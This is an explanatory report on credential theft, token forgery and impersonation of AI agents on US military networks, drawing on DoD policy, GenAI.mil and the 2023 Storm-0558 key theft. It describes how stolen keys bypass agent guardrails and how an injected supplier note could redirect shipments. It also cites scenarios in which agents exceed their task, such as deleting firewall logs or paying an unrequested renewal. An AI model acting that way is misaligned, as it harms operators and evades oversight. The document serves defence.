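# Stolen credentials and impersonation of AI agents on military networks

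## How AI agents log in and what a stolen credential gives an intruder

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps, such as querying a database or filing an order, and carry them out through other systems. Those systems accept only requests that come with a credential, meaning a password, key, token, certificate or anything else they take as proof of identity or permission. An intruder who steals an agent's credential can issue commands that a network carries out and records as authorised.

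*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes how intruders steal AI agents' credentials. Agents prove their identity to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens. Intruders steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Most publicly documented cases come from civilian government and commercial systems. Military networks use many of the same login methods, so these thefts would work in a fairly similar way there, though some military safeguards are stricter.

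### Accounts, tokens and issuers

A system makes two checks before it acts on a request. Authentication confirms that a claimed identity is genuine, and authorisation determines whether that identity is allowed the access requested. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Design* (2020), the Pentagon's general plan for logins, the system first confirms the identity and then applies a rule that the data's owner has set. The rule can take account of the person's role and clearance, as well as the device, time and location.

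People in the US military usually authenticate with a certificate on a smart card. The certificate ties a person's identity to a public key, which is mathematically linked to a private key kept secret on the card's chip. The chip uses the private key to answer a challenge, and any system can check the answer with the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The Department of Defense's October 2025 memo, *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks*, makes certificates the preferred login and, with few exceptions, bars the use of a password alone. The memo does not apply to non-person entities, the department's term for devices and programs that have their own digital identity, so its bar on using a password alone does not cover the accounts that agents use. Those accounts come under other rules.

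Software logs in through a service account, which is held by software rather than a person. The 2020 design counts AI tools among the possible non-person entities and requires a person or organisation to answer for the behaviour of each one. The program typically keeps a key or other secret on the machine where it runs, and this is often the weak point. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-protected agent logins, lists a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, gathered 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets, and any program on the machine could read the keys and tokens stored on disk. The attack hit developers' computers, not military servers, but storing a readable key on disk would be a weakness on a military server too.

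Having every database check every card and key is awkward, so many networks give the job to an issuer, a service that creates and signs tokens and whose signature other systems trust (the Pentagon calls it an identity provider). A token is a digital pass that carries the holder's identity, an expiry time and usually a scope, which is the set of actions and data it permits. The issuer signs the token with its private key, and every other system holds the matching public key, so it can check the signature without contacting the issuer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names the two standards most relevant here. OAuth covers the tokens that grant access, and OpenID Connect builds on it with tokens that carry information about who has logged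 in.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that whoever captures one can replay it, whereas a key-bound token works only if the presenter also proves they hold a matching secret key. In the paper's survey of the field, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with each request, and the rest lend them credentials made for human staff. Those figures describe businesses, and military practice may well be stricter.

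### A request for spare parts

Suppose a military base runs a supply agent. This example is invented but plausible. According to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026), the Marines are building tools to help maintainers identify aircraft parts and order them more efficiently. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC GenAI Workshop Agenda* (2026) lists a talk on an agent for GCSS-MC. *The Agile AI Advantage*, a case study by the contractor CACI, describes GCSS-MC as the service's core system of record for supply and maintenance.

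An officer at the base puts a smart card into a reader and types a PIN. The credential at this step is the certificate on the card. The issuer checks the certificate and returns a token to the officer's browser. The browser sends that token with each message to the agent, so the card isn't needed again during the session. The officer types that the squadron needs six fuel pumps by Friday and asks the agent to find some and have them moved.

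The agent then logs in with its own service account, whose private key is stored on the agent's server. It uses the key to authenticate to the issuer and receives a second token, in the agent's name, whose scope covers reading stock records and filing transfer orders. It presents this token to the stock database, which checks the signature, expiry time and scope, then returns a list of depots that hold the pumps. The model picks a depot, and the agent presents the same token to the ordering system, which makes the same checks and files the order.

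The example involves two authentications, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats as distinct problems. One establishes that the agent is the software it claims to be. The other establishes who the human is and what authority that human meant to hand over. Nothing in the example links the two. The order carries the agent's name, and the officer's name appears only in the issuer's login record and in the agent's own log of the conversation. The paper describes a different gap in many current systems, where an agent's calls are indistinguishable from the user's in the logs. Delegation, in which a person passes limited authority to an agent and the record names both, would close either gap.

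An investigator at the base would have four logs. The issuer's log records both logins, the agent's log records the conversation, and the database and the ordering system each keep a log of their own.

### Three captures and the traces they leave

An intruder who copies the agent's token, or the private key used to obtain new tokens, can connect directly to the database and the ordering system and act as the agent. This is called agent impersonation. The model never receives the requests, so it can't block them, even if the base has instructed it to refuse orders for ammunition or to ask the officer before moving anything large. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that intruders can bypass behavioural guardrails in this way. The token's scope and expiry time still limit the intruder. Expiry hardly matters if the intruder has the private key, because they can obtain new tokens until somebody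 revokes the key, that is, cancels it before it expires.

The database and ordering system logs would look ordinary, showing the right account, a valid signature and permitted actions. The evidence would be in mismatches, such as an order with no corresponding conversation in the agent's own log, or a connection from a machine that does not run the agent. Attestation, which provides signed evidence of which software is running and on which machine, is meant to detect the second kind. *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises defenders to audit the use of service credentials and look for unusual activity, such as a dormant application becoming active again. The advice is sound, but that particular sign would not appear for a supply agent in constant use.

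An intruder who steals the user's login can pose as the officer and give instructions to the real agent, which is user impersonation. Copying the smart card's private key would be hard because the chip holds it. The Department of Defense's 2020 design reserves its highest grade of login for keys in hardware. The token in the officer's browser is an easier target if it is a bearer token. The agent's own precautions still apply, as do any limits on what the officer may request, but the intruder can make requests in plain English without knowing anything about the database or the ordering system.

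This time the logs are consistent. The issuer recorded a real login, the conversation contains a request in the officer's name, and the order came from the proper account on the proper server. An investigator would have to look for something odd about the request itself or about the session, such as an unfamiliar device or a strange hour, though it might be quicker to ask the officer whether they made the request.

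An intruder who steals the issuer's signing key can make tokens with any scope and lifetime for the officer, the agent or anyone else who logs in through the issuer. In December 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) described cases in which intruders had stolen keys from single sign-on systems, where one login opens many services, and could then impersonate any legitimate user. The receiving systems cannot detect the forgery from the signature, because the signature is genuine. CISA's alert describes the same problem in Microsoft's cloud, where forged claims reach services that do not check them against the identity provider.

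A forged token leaves a gap in the records, because the ordering system logs a login but the issuer has no record of creating the token. RootGuard's *Golden Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML)*, a guide to this attack on Microsoft's login servers, suggests comparing the two logs for missing entries. Y-Security's *DET0148 Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025), a copy of guidance from the research organisation MITRE, adds a search for tokens with abnormal lifetimes or claims. Both methods assume that someone holds both logs. The Pentagon's design has each system create its own log and leaves combined review to a service at whatever level of the department runs one. If different commands own the issuer and the ordering system, the comparison could easily never happen.

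Systems rely on a central issuer's signing key because, according to the design, having each system check every credential directly has proved difficult and expensive, and in some cases technically infeasible. The central issuer removes that burden, but its key needs exceptional protection, including background checks on administrators and rules that no one person can run the service alone. A system that still checks smart cards directly would not accept a token forged with that key.

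### Why an agent changes the damage

An AI agent's account differs from an ordinary service account mainly in how much it can reach. Thieves were stealing service-account credentials long before AI agents existed, and a script with a stolen key is already fast. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that a Marine planner checking whether a deployed unit has everything it needs must query several separate databases and cross-reference supply levels with maintenance records. The Marine Corps is testing an AI platform to simplify the job. Software that takes over such work needs access to all those records, while an ordinary service account might connect one program to one database.

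Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a 2026 conference that AI had "completely spun Zero Trust on its head", according to the news site Forkast. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request, regardless of where it comes from. It restricts access, and Cossa complained that agents need a great deal of it. I think he too readily assumes that agents must have such broad access.

 

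[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "That treats breadth too readily as a fact of nature."]

Operators choose how much access to grant. The supply agent could read ten databases but have permission to write to only one. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation that grants far more. To reduce friction, it gives a procurement agent wide access to finance, email and contracts, and it reviews the permissions only once. An intruder who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains all of the agent's access, and the resulting payments look legitimate in the audit logs.

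Speed also helps an intruder, partly because it makes misuse harder to notice. An ordinary service account tends to repeat the same few queries, so a strange one stands out. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same prompt can lead an agent to take materially different actions, and conclude that behaviour cannot serve as a signal of identity. Two hundred assorted queries in a minute may be normal for the supply agent, and few people could review them as they happen.

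An agent can also turn one loose instruction into many actions. This helps only an intruder who holds the officer's login, because one who uses the agent's key bypasses the model. An ordering form requires a part number and a quantity, but the supply agent might accept a request to move everything the squadron could need to another depot, and file hundreds of orders. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

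OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent processing invoices would each handle a subscription that is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a superior. The conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal is part of its task and try to pay. OpenAI suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can finish before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

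Requiring a depot officer to approve the supply agent's large transfers would lower that maximum whether the intruder held the agent's key or the requesting officer's login. It would help much less against a stolen signing key, because the intruder could use that key to forge the depot officer's login as well. It also would not protect the data the agent can read. Stock records may reveal which aircraft a base can keep flying, and that disclosure cannot be undone.

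### Prompt injection needs no stolen credential

In prompt injection, hostile text misleads an agent. Suppose a supplier's note in the stock database contains an instruction for any software that reads it to send shipments to a different address. The agent reads the note while looking for fuel pumps and may follow it, because the model receives both data and instructions as text. The logs would correctly show a genuine officer, the real agent and a valid token. The useful evidence would be the note itself and the difference between what the officer requested and what the agent ordered.

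Stronger logins do not solve prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues call it a confused-deputy problem, because attacker-controlled input induces a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges against the wrong target. Booth and colleagues therefore ask about prompt injection separately from authentication and authorisation. OpenAI also says defenders should test for the two problems differently, by confirming that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action in the case of prompt injection, and that scope, replay protection and revocation work as intended in the case of stolen authority.

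The difference between a stolen key and injected instructions matters most after an attack. Revoking the supply agent's key shuts out a thief who copied it, but an agent with a new key will still read the note containing the injected instructions. Giving the key a narrow scope limits the harm in both cases. Injected text might also lead to credential theft by inducing an agent to disclose a token it can read. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's context window, the text the model works from.

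## The Pentagon's AI agents and the accounts they run under

The US Defense Department gives its staff AI agents through GenAI.mil, an online platform for commercial AI models. The department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched the platform on 9 December 2025 for about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors (War Department, 2025). The platform is rated Impact Level 5 (IL5), so it can hold sensitive unclassified information but not classified information.

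Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, also at IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was on the original list, but a dispute over contract terms kept it off the platform. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

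GenAI.mil passed a million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Later figures are hard to reconcile. On 22 September 2026, a senior official put the total at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom use generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The lower figure may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley 2026) had given nearly the same total on 2 July. By either September count, well over a million people have a login that an intruder could use to pose as them.

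### A hundred thousand agents in five weeks

In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build their own agents by describing a task in plain English instead of writing code. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, gives modest examples, such as drafting award submissions or breaking a large project into a checklist. The War Department's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds that the agents can perform multi-step tasks, use data from various sources and be shared with whole teams for immediate use.

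By mid-April, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*). A session is one use of one agent by one person. That averages about eleven sessions per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so many others must have hardly been used.

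Two weeks later the department referred to "hundreds of thousands of agents" without explaining how it counted them. Managers were pushing staff to adopt the platform. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, says of the workforce, "they're pressurized to use it".

Thousands of forgotten agents would be a serious hazard if each had its own service account, because an attacker could steal the credentials for any of these unmonitored accounts. An agent that can act only while its user is logged in leaves no such account behind. The risk therefore depends on what the agents can access and whose accounts they run under.

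### What the agents can reach, and as whom

At first the agents could reach very little. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried the tool and described it in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. Schaeffer's agent wrote a news brief every morning but could not email it. It could draw only on public sources and uploaded files, and could not open the department's email or its SharePoint document stores. Anyone who took over such an agent would have gained its instructions and any files its builder had uploaded, which might be sensitive, but no route into other systems.

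The department has since connected more data to GenAI.mil. In June the CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, began moving in the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search engine holding more than 50,000 defence policy documents. A larger step is the link to the War Data Platform, which gathers logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data from across the department. Olness (2026), a manager in the Defense Standardization Program Office, explains in the briefing *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* that users can connect their agents directly to this platform and query live data.

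The briefing is the most detailed official account of agent access in public, but it needs some caution. Its slides list public release as pending, a backup slide reproduces Olness's prompt asking an AI model to help draft the briefing, and several examples describe imagined future uses. According to the briefing, a user needs a Common Access Card (the department's smart card) and a connection to an unclassified government network. The AI inherits that user's permissions on the War Data Platform, so it cannot query a dataset the user may not see.

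So the most valuable credential to steal on GenAI.mil may be a person's login session. An intruder with a stolen session and access to the government network could query the data through the agent as that person. Inherited permissions would limit the intruder to data the victim is allowed to see, but that can be a lot. One of Olness's example queries is for every microcircuit bought in the past 24 months that failed a thermal shock test, along with its suppliers. The results, which would help an engineer choose better parts, would also show an adversary which parts are weak.

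Olness also warns that combining unclassified datasets can produce classified information. Analysts have always been able to do this by hand, but an agent does it much faster. The IL5 grade applies to each record separately, so it may understate what an intruder could quickly assemble from them.

The department has not published how the inheritance works, and the design greatly affects what a thief could access. GenAI.mil might send the War Data Platform a token in the user's name. A thief who copied that token would get one person's access until it expired. Or GenAI.mil might use a powerful service account of its own and look up each user's permissions before it runs a query. A thief who stole that account's credential could skip the lookup and read everything the account could read. Users would notice no difference between the two designs, and Olness's description fits either.

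Olness's phrase "your specific WDP permissions" suggests that a shared agent works with the permissions of the person running it, not those of its builder, but no official page confirms this. The public documents also don't show whether the data platform logs the agent's identity as well as the person's. Schaeffer mentions a new programming interface that lets other software call GenAI.mil. If it uses fixed keys, as many commercial interfaces do, developers will store those keys on their own machines. The malicious Nx software searched developers' machines for secrets in 2025.

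### Cards for people, certificates for software

A program cannot put a Common Access Card into a reader, so for years many federal agencies let software use a person's credentials. FedScoop's *Defense agency surmounts ‘big’ security challenge for robotic process automation* describes how the Defense Logistics Agency found an alternative. Its bots imitated a worker's keystrokes and mouse clicks to move data between systems, and were not AI agents. Such a bot usually used credentials from an employee's laptop and could run only while the employee was working, but the agency wanted bots that ran around the clock. Around 2019, after nine months of work, the agency ran a bot that had its own certificate and its own account in the agency's business system.

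The agency's manager called this a big technical challenge. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology, thought the technology already existed and the difficulty was in policy and procedure. Both may be right, since the logistics agency had to adapt systems that had been built, under earlier policy, around cards for people.

The Department of Defense's *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* (2023) includes "artificial intelligence bots" among its non-person entities. It requires a program that acts as a user to meet the same login standards as a person who wants the same data. The department's *Access Management for DoD Information Systems* (2024) also requires such a program to have its own identity, its own account and a certificate from a special issuing portal. It prohibits giving the program an identifier that also belongs to a person.

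A program generally needs a sponsor to vouch for it before it can get its first certificate. The certificate works like the one on a smart card, but the program's private key may be less well protected. For connections between machines, the 2023 instruction allows keys to be held in either software or hardware. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to copy a key held in software. A key held in hardware is much harder to copy, though the intruder could still use it from the captured server.

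The instruction also makes an exception for cloud services whose management interfaces do not support certificates. A tool may log in to such a service with a single factor, such as a password or fixed key, if the vendor's security plan documents this and the department's cloud authorisation office approves. GenAI.mil is built on commercial cloud products, so the exception could apply to parts of it, but no public document shows whether it does.

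It is unclear how these rules apply to agents that inherit a user's permissions. While a person is at the keyboard asking questions, the agent is arguably just that person's tool, like a spreadsheet macro. But the 2024 instruction lists unattended bots among the programs that need their own identities, and Schaeffer's agent ran on a schedule. It read only public news, so little was at stake. An agent that queried supply records every night under an absent analyst's permissions would closely resemble an unattended bot, and the department has not said publicly how it would treat such an agent.

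If agents had separate identities, the department could give an agent less access than its user has and revoke that access without locking the user out, but someone would have to manage a hundred thousand accounts. Letting agents inherit their users' permissions avoids that work and leaves no idle accounts behind, though it tends to give an agent everything its user may see, including data unrelated to its task.

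Inherited permissions also make an investigation harder. The 2024 instruction requires each system's log to record who asked for what, when, and whether the system allowed it. A log could meet that requirement even if it listed the agent's queries under the analyst's name alone. The instruction also requires owners to review their logs for suspicious activity at least once a week. Weekly review might catch a clerk who copies files for months, but an agent could hand over the same files long before the first review.

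### What isolation does for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced that it would bring commercial AI onto its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover IL6, for secret data, and IL7, a semi-official term for the most restricted systems. Some of the companies were still settling details, and the announcements gave no date for when the models would arrive, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In September a senior official, James Mazol, still spoke of the spread of frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a future step, Harper reports.

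Claude was already running on some of these networks as part of Maven, a military software toolkit from Palantir. But the department has published nothing about what accounts agents will use there, or whether staff will be able to build their own agents as they do on GenAI.mil.

The classified networks are separate from the public internet, so someone abroad who stole a token for a secret system could not use it without first getting into the network, perhaps through an insider, a contractor's machine or a tampered software update. The thief would then need a way to get the data out. By contrast, a stolen token for an ordinary commercial cloud service often works from anywhere.

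Logins are separate as well. Under the Department of Defense's *Interim Digital Authentication Guidelines*, a 2018 memo since replaced, people on the secret network logged in mainly with a dedicated hardware device rather than the Common Access Card. Where logins are still separate, an intruder who captures an officer's session on GenAI.mil cannot use it on the secret network.

Isolating a network protects it much less once an intruder is inside. A stolen bearer token works on a secret network as it does on any other. The intruder might also be an employee who is authorized to be in the building. In the essay *Identity-Centric Warfare*, Rosario, a Marine captain who oversees identity and access management for the service, uses Edward Snowden as the model for this danger. Snowden, a contractor, leaked National Security Agency files in 2013 and did not have to break in to get them.

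Isolation can even lead to weaker logins. The 2023 instruction lets software on some closed networks authenticate with a single factor, on the theory that locked rooms and the lack of outside connections compensate for the weaker login. The exception covers only networks with no external connection to live operational ones, so it should not extend to the main secret network. A unit with poor communications may also fall back on passwords if the official responsible for the system accepts the risk. That is reasonable for a ship or a forward base, but a password is easy to copy and reuse, and a unit that has lost its connection may not learn that headquarters has revoked a credential.

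Fewer of the public rules apply to the more secret systems. The 2023 instruction on logins does not apply to systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, the category for intelligence sources and methods. The 2024 instruction on access names the top-secret network but leaves out systems run by special access programs, which have their own controls. Mazol listed those programs among the places where frontier models will go. Their safeguards may well be stricter than the published ones, but outsiders cannot check.

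### A replacement for the department's identity system

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, is looking for a company to build a prototype of a new identity system. It published the request in early November 2026 and gave vendors until 30 November to submit proposals (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The system would cover IL5 and IL6 and run in the cloud on commercial software. DISA already has orders to provide a department-wide identity service up to the secret level by September 2027.

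It describes three problems with the present system. The directories that record identities are fragmented. FedHub, a service that lets users work outside their own branch of the military, causes "severe latency". Older authorisation models prevent the system from weighing users' attributes when they make a request.

That last fault matters for stolen logins because an unusual device or login time may be the only sign that an intruder is posing as an officer. A system that relies on permissions set months ago, without checking again, will miss that sign. With fragmented directories, an administrator might also disable an agent's account in one directory but leave a working copy in another.

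DISA also reports that some workflows fail to keep roles separate. For AI agents, this could undo one of the better safeguards, a second person's approval of a large order. If one agent can both prepare and approve an order, a thief needs only that agent's credential to do both. The 2024 instruction forbids using software to get around such separation.

A central identity service would make it easier to see and revoke an agent's permissions, but it would also concentrate risk in its signing key. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave each part of the department 180 days to plan how to move its secret systems onto the shared service, so many of them should eventually rely on the same issuer.

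The 2023 instruction limits that risk somewhat. An issuer may not vouch for a login at a higher grade than the protection on its own signing key supports. If it keeps the key in software, it may certify only the lower and middle grades, even when the person used the strongest kind of card. This helps against theft only if each receiving system knows the issuer's limit and enforces it, because a thief who holds the key could write any grade into a forged token.

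DISA has not made its detailed requirements public. The parts that Mitchell quotes refer to users and to knowing "who is on the network", but do not mention AI agents. The intelligence community seems no further along. Its chief information officer has proposed what Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) calls "digital birth certificates" for agents, but PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the community has no unified way to identify them across agencies.

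### No publicly known theft

None of these official documents and news reports describes the theft of a military AI agent's credential. That is weak evidence that no theft has happened. GenAI.mil is only a year old, and its agents have had access to valuable data for only months. The department would have good reasons to keep a theft quiet. It might not even know of one, because someone who used a stolen session carefully would leave records that look like an employee's ordinary work.

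The closest published example is a story Rosario invented to open the essay. A task force sets up an agent to handle planning and supply paperwork. Its developers give it broad permissions to get the prototype working and never remove them, and its credentials stay cached on the system. Months later, during a busy period, the agent takes in a compromised input and carries out a series of supply actions that look normal. The command has to stop and reverse them, and nobody can determine who authorised them.

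This story is closer to prompt injection, because it involves a compromised input and no stolen credential. But a thief who found the cached credentials would have had the same permissions as the agent, and could have used them without waiting for it to make a mistake.

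## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key and the State Department's email

In May and June 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft named the group Storm-0558 and linked it to China. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private security experts. No AI agent was involved, but agents also log in with signed tokens, so a thief with an issuer's key could impersonate them the same way.

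The intruders got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts worldwide. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee. Some victims were working on the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing.

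### Why an old consumer key opened government mail

Microsoft issues the login tokens for everyone who uses its cloud, including its email service, Exchange Online. A thief with its signing key can therefore create a valid token for any of those users, which Microsoft (2023) calls token forgery.

The stolen key should not have worked on government email. Microsoft created it in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, while companies and agencies used a separate enterprise system with its own keys. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021.

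The key stayed active past that date because Microsoft still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, the company stopped replacing them altogether. It had automated replacement for enterprise keys but not yet for consumer ones, and it had no alarm to warn staff that an active key was getting old.

In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, to help customers whose applications served both kinds of account. A service that used the shared list had to check that a token's signature was valid and that the key belonged to the right system. Microsoft's software library made only the first check. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the developers who moved the mail service to the shared list in 2022 assumed the library made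 both. After the move, the service would accept a token signed with a consumer key for access to a government mailbox.

Together, the old key and the missing check gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, according to the Board. They used only a little of this access, perhaps to avoid detection. The key could also have given them access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's logins, if those applications accepted consumer accounts or also lacked the check. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

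### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team saw odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alarm that the team had nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi went off several times. It used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. The team had recorded which programs normally read State's mail and how they usually behaved, so that the alarm would detect anything unfamiliar. Some earlier alerts had been false, and this activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

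State could see the log because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, a premium plan for government agencies. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought it. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about its intrusion a week after State discovered its own. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging for Commerce, but could not supply records for earlier weeks because it had not collected them. At first it told Commerce that the intruders had taken data on 21 June. Logs later showed that they had been reading the department's mail since 6 June.

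The licence alone would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations studied this enormous log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. State's analysts, however, had spent three years dealing with suspicious mailbox access. They also chose a good log to study. CISA later re-enacted the intrusion, apart from the forgery, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving records there.

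Microsoft took ten days after the alarm to work out what had happened. It first assumed that malware had stolen genuine tokens from users' devices. Because Microsoft told them this, British investigators spent two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as they could, which proved fruitless. Microsoft's analysts then found that the mail service had accepted logins that did not match any token in the issuer's records. Microsoft could compare the two sets of logs because it ran both the issuer and the mail service.

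On 26 June the analysts identified the consumer key. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so every request that carried such a token had to come from the intruders. They would have been harder to trace if they had stolen an enterprise key.

### Nobody knows how the intruders got the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. They ranged from an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer powerful enough to break the cryptography.

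In September 2023 Microsoft explained how the intruders had probably obtained the key. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, had accidentally included the key. Staff had moved the crash dump to a less protected network to study the fault, and the intruders had reached it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this explanation, because it had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It still thought an operational error had let the key out of the secure system. The Board criticised the delay, since Microsoft had admitted the mistake to the Board four months earlier.

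The intruders entered Microsoft's network as one of its engineers at some point between April and August 2021, by replaying a token they had captured. The engineer had worked at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and received a Microsoft corporate login after the purchase. Microsoft believes the intruders had compromised the engineer's device. They were looking for documents about identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that connects this break-in to the stolen key, and it no longer had the logs that might have settled the question.

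The Board could not establish whether the intruders had taken other keys. It also pointed out that a company that does not know how it lost a key cannot know whether another could be taken the same way. Two years after the intrusion, Microsoft (2025) still referred to the methods it "suspected".

### What a forged token would do to the supply agent

If intruders stole the signing key of the issuer that serves the supply agent's base, they could forge tokens in the officer's name or the agent's. Keeping the officer's smart card and the agent's private key safe would not prevent this, because the issuer checks those credentials before it creates a token, and the forgers skip that step. For the same reason, cancelling the card and revoking the agent's key would not shut them out.

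The base would need a new signing key for the issuer, and every system that trusted the old key would have to stop accepting it. Microsoft's repairs in 2023 ran from 24 June to 3 July and included clearing stored data derived from the stolen key. Suddenly changing the key on a military network could interrupt logins for everyone, possibly in the middle of an operation. Regular automatic replacement limits how long a stolen key works and gives operators practice for an emergency.

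Storm-0558 used scripts to copy mail, and Microsoft saw no sign that it did anything else. An intruder with a forged token for the supply agent could also file orders.

An alarm like State's might work for the stock database, because the agent's queries should always come from the same program and machine, however much the queries vary. The database would have to log what each program reads as well as what it changes, because a spy might read data without changing any.

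The Board found that other cloud companies had made forgery harder well before 2023. Google relies as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry in the database, so it fails even if its signature is valid. The Board warns that this check cannot cover outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Military systems that share one issuer might have a similar problem, and a ship out of contact could not check the database.

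The Board also recommends separate signing keys for separate customers, so that one theft exposes fewer customers. For the Pentagon, that could mean a key for each service or command, though it would then have more keys to protect. Key-bound tokens, which the Board also recommends, would do less against someone with the issuer's key, who could create a token bound to their own key.

### Better-protected keys and wider logging

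By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the signing keys for its public and US government clouds into hardware security modules and was replacing the keys automatically. These dedicated devices sign tokens internally and are designed never to release the key, so a memory snapshot from a server that uses one should not contain it.

An intruder who controlled the signing service could still use the hardware module to sign forged tokens. Microsoft has also been moving the signing services to confidential virtual machines, which use hardware protection to keep other software from reading their memory. It had moved the consumer service by April 2025. By that November, it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens, according to its progress table.

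The same table addresses the missing check by reporting that standard libraries now validate more than 94% of the enterprise tokens used within Microsoft. Other code handles the rest, and its developers could still forget to check which system a key belongs to. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 98.7% isolation of credentials that could let an intruder cross from one environment to another. These are the company's own figures, and a small remainder can still matter a great deal if it includes an important system. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts only three of the security programme's objectives as fully met.

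Logging has improved too. In February 2024 CISA announced that all civilian federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, regardless of licence. Microsoft would also keep the logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. According to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook*, the Defense Department was among the first to receive them. The logs cover Microsoft products such as email and SharePoint, so a base would still need separate records for its stock database and its agent.

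The Board wants logs about signing keys kept much longer, for the whole time a key is in use plus at least two years. Microsoft's minimum for security logs is two years. Two years of logs might not have explained the 2023 theft, because in June 2023 they would have gone back only to June 2021, and the intruders may have entered Microsoft's network in April 2021.

### The Entra flaw of 2025

In July 2025 a Dutch security researcher found a way to impersonate users of Entra ID, Microsoft's enterprise login system, without stealing a signing key. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, received the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to The Hacker News (2025).

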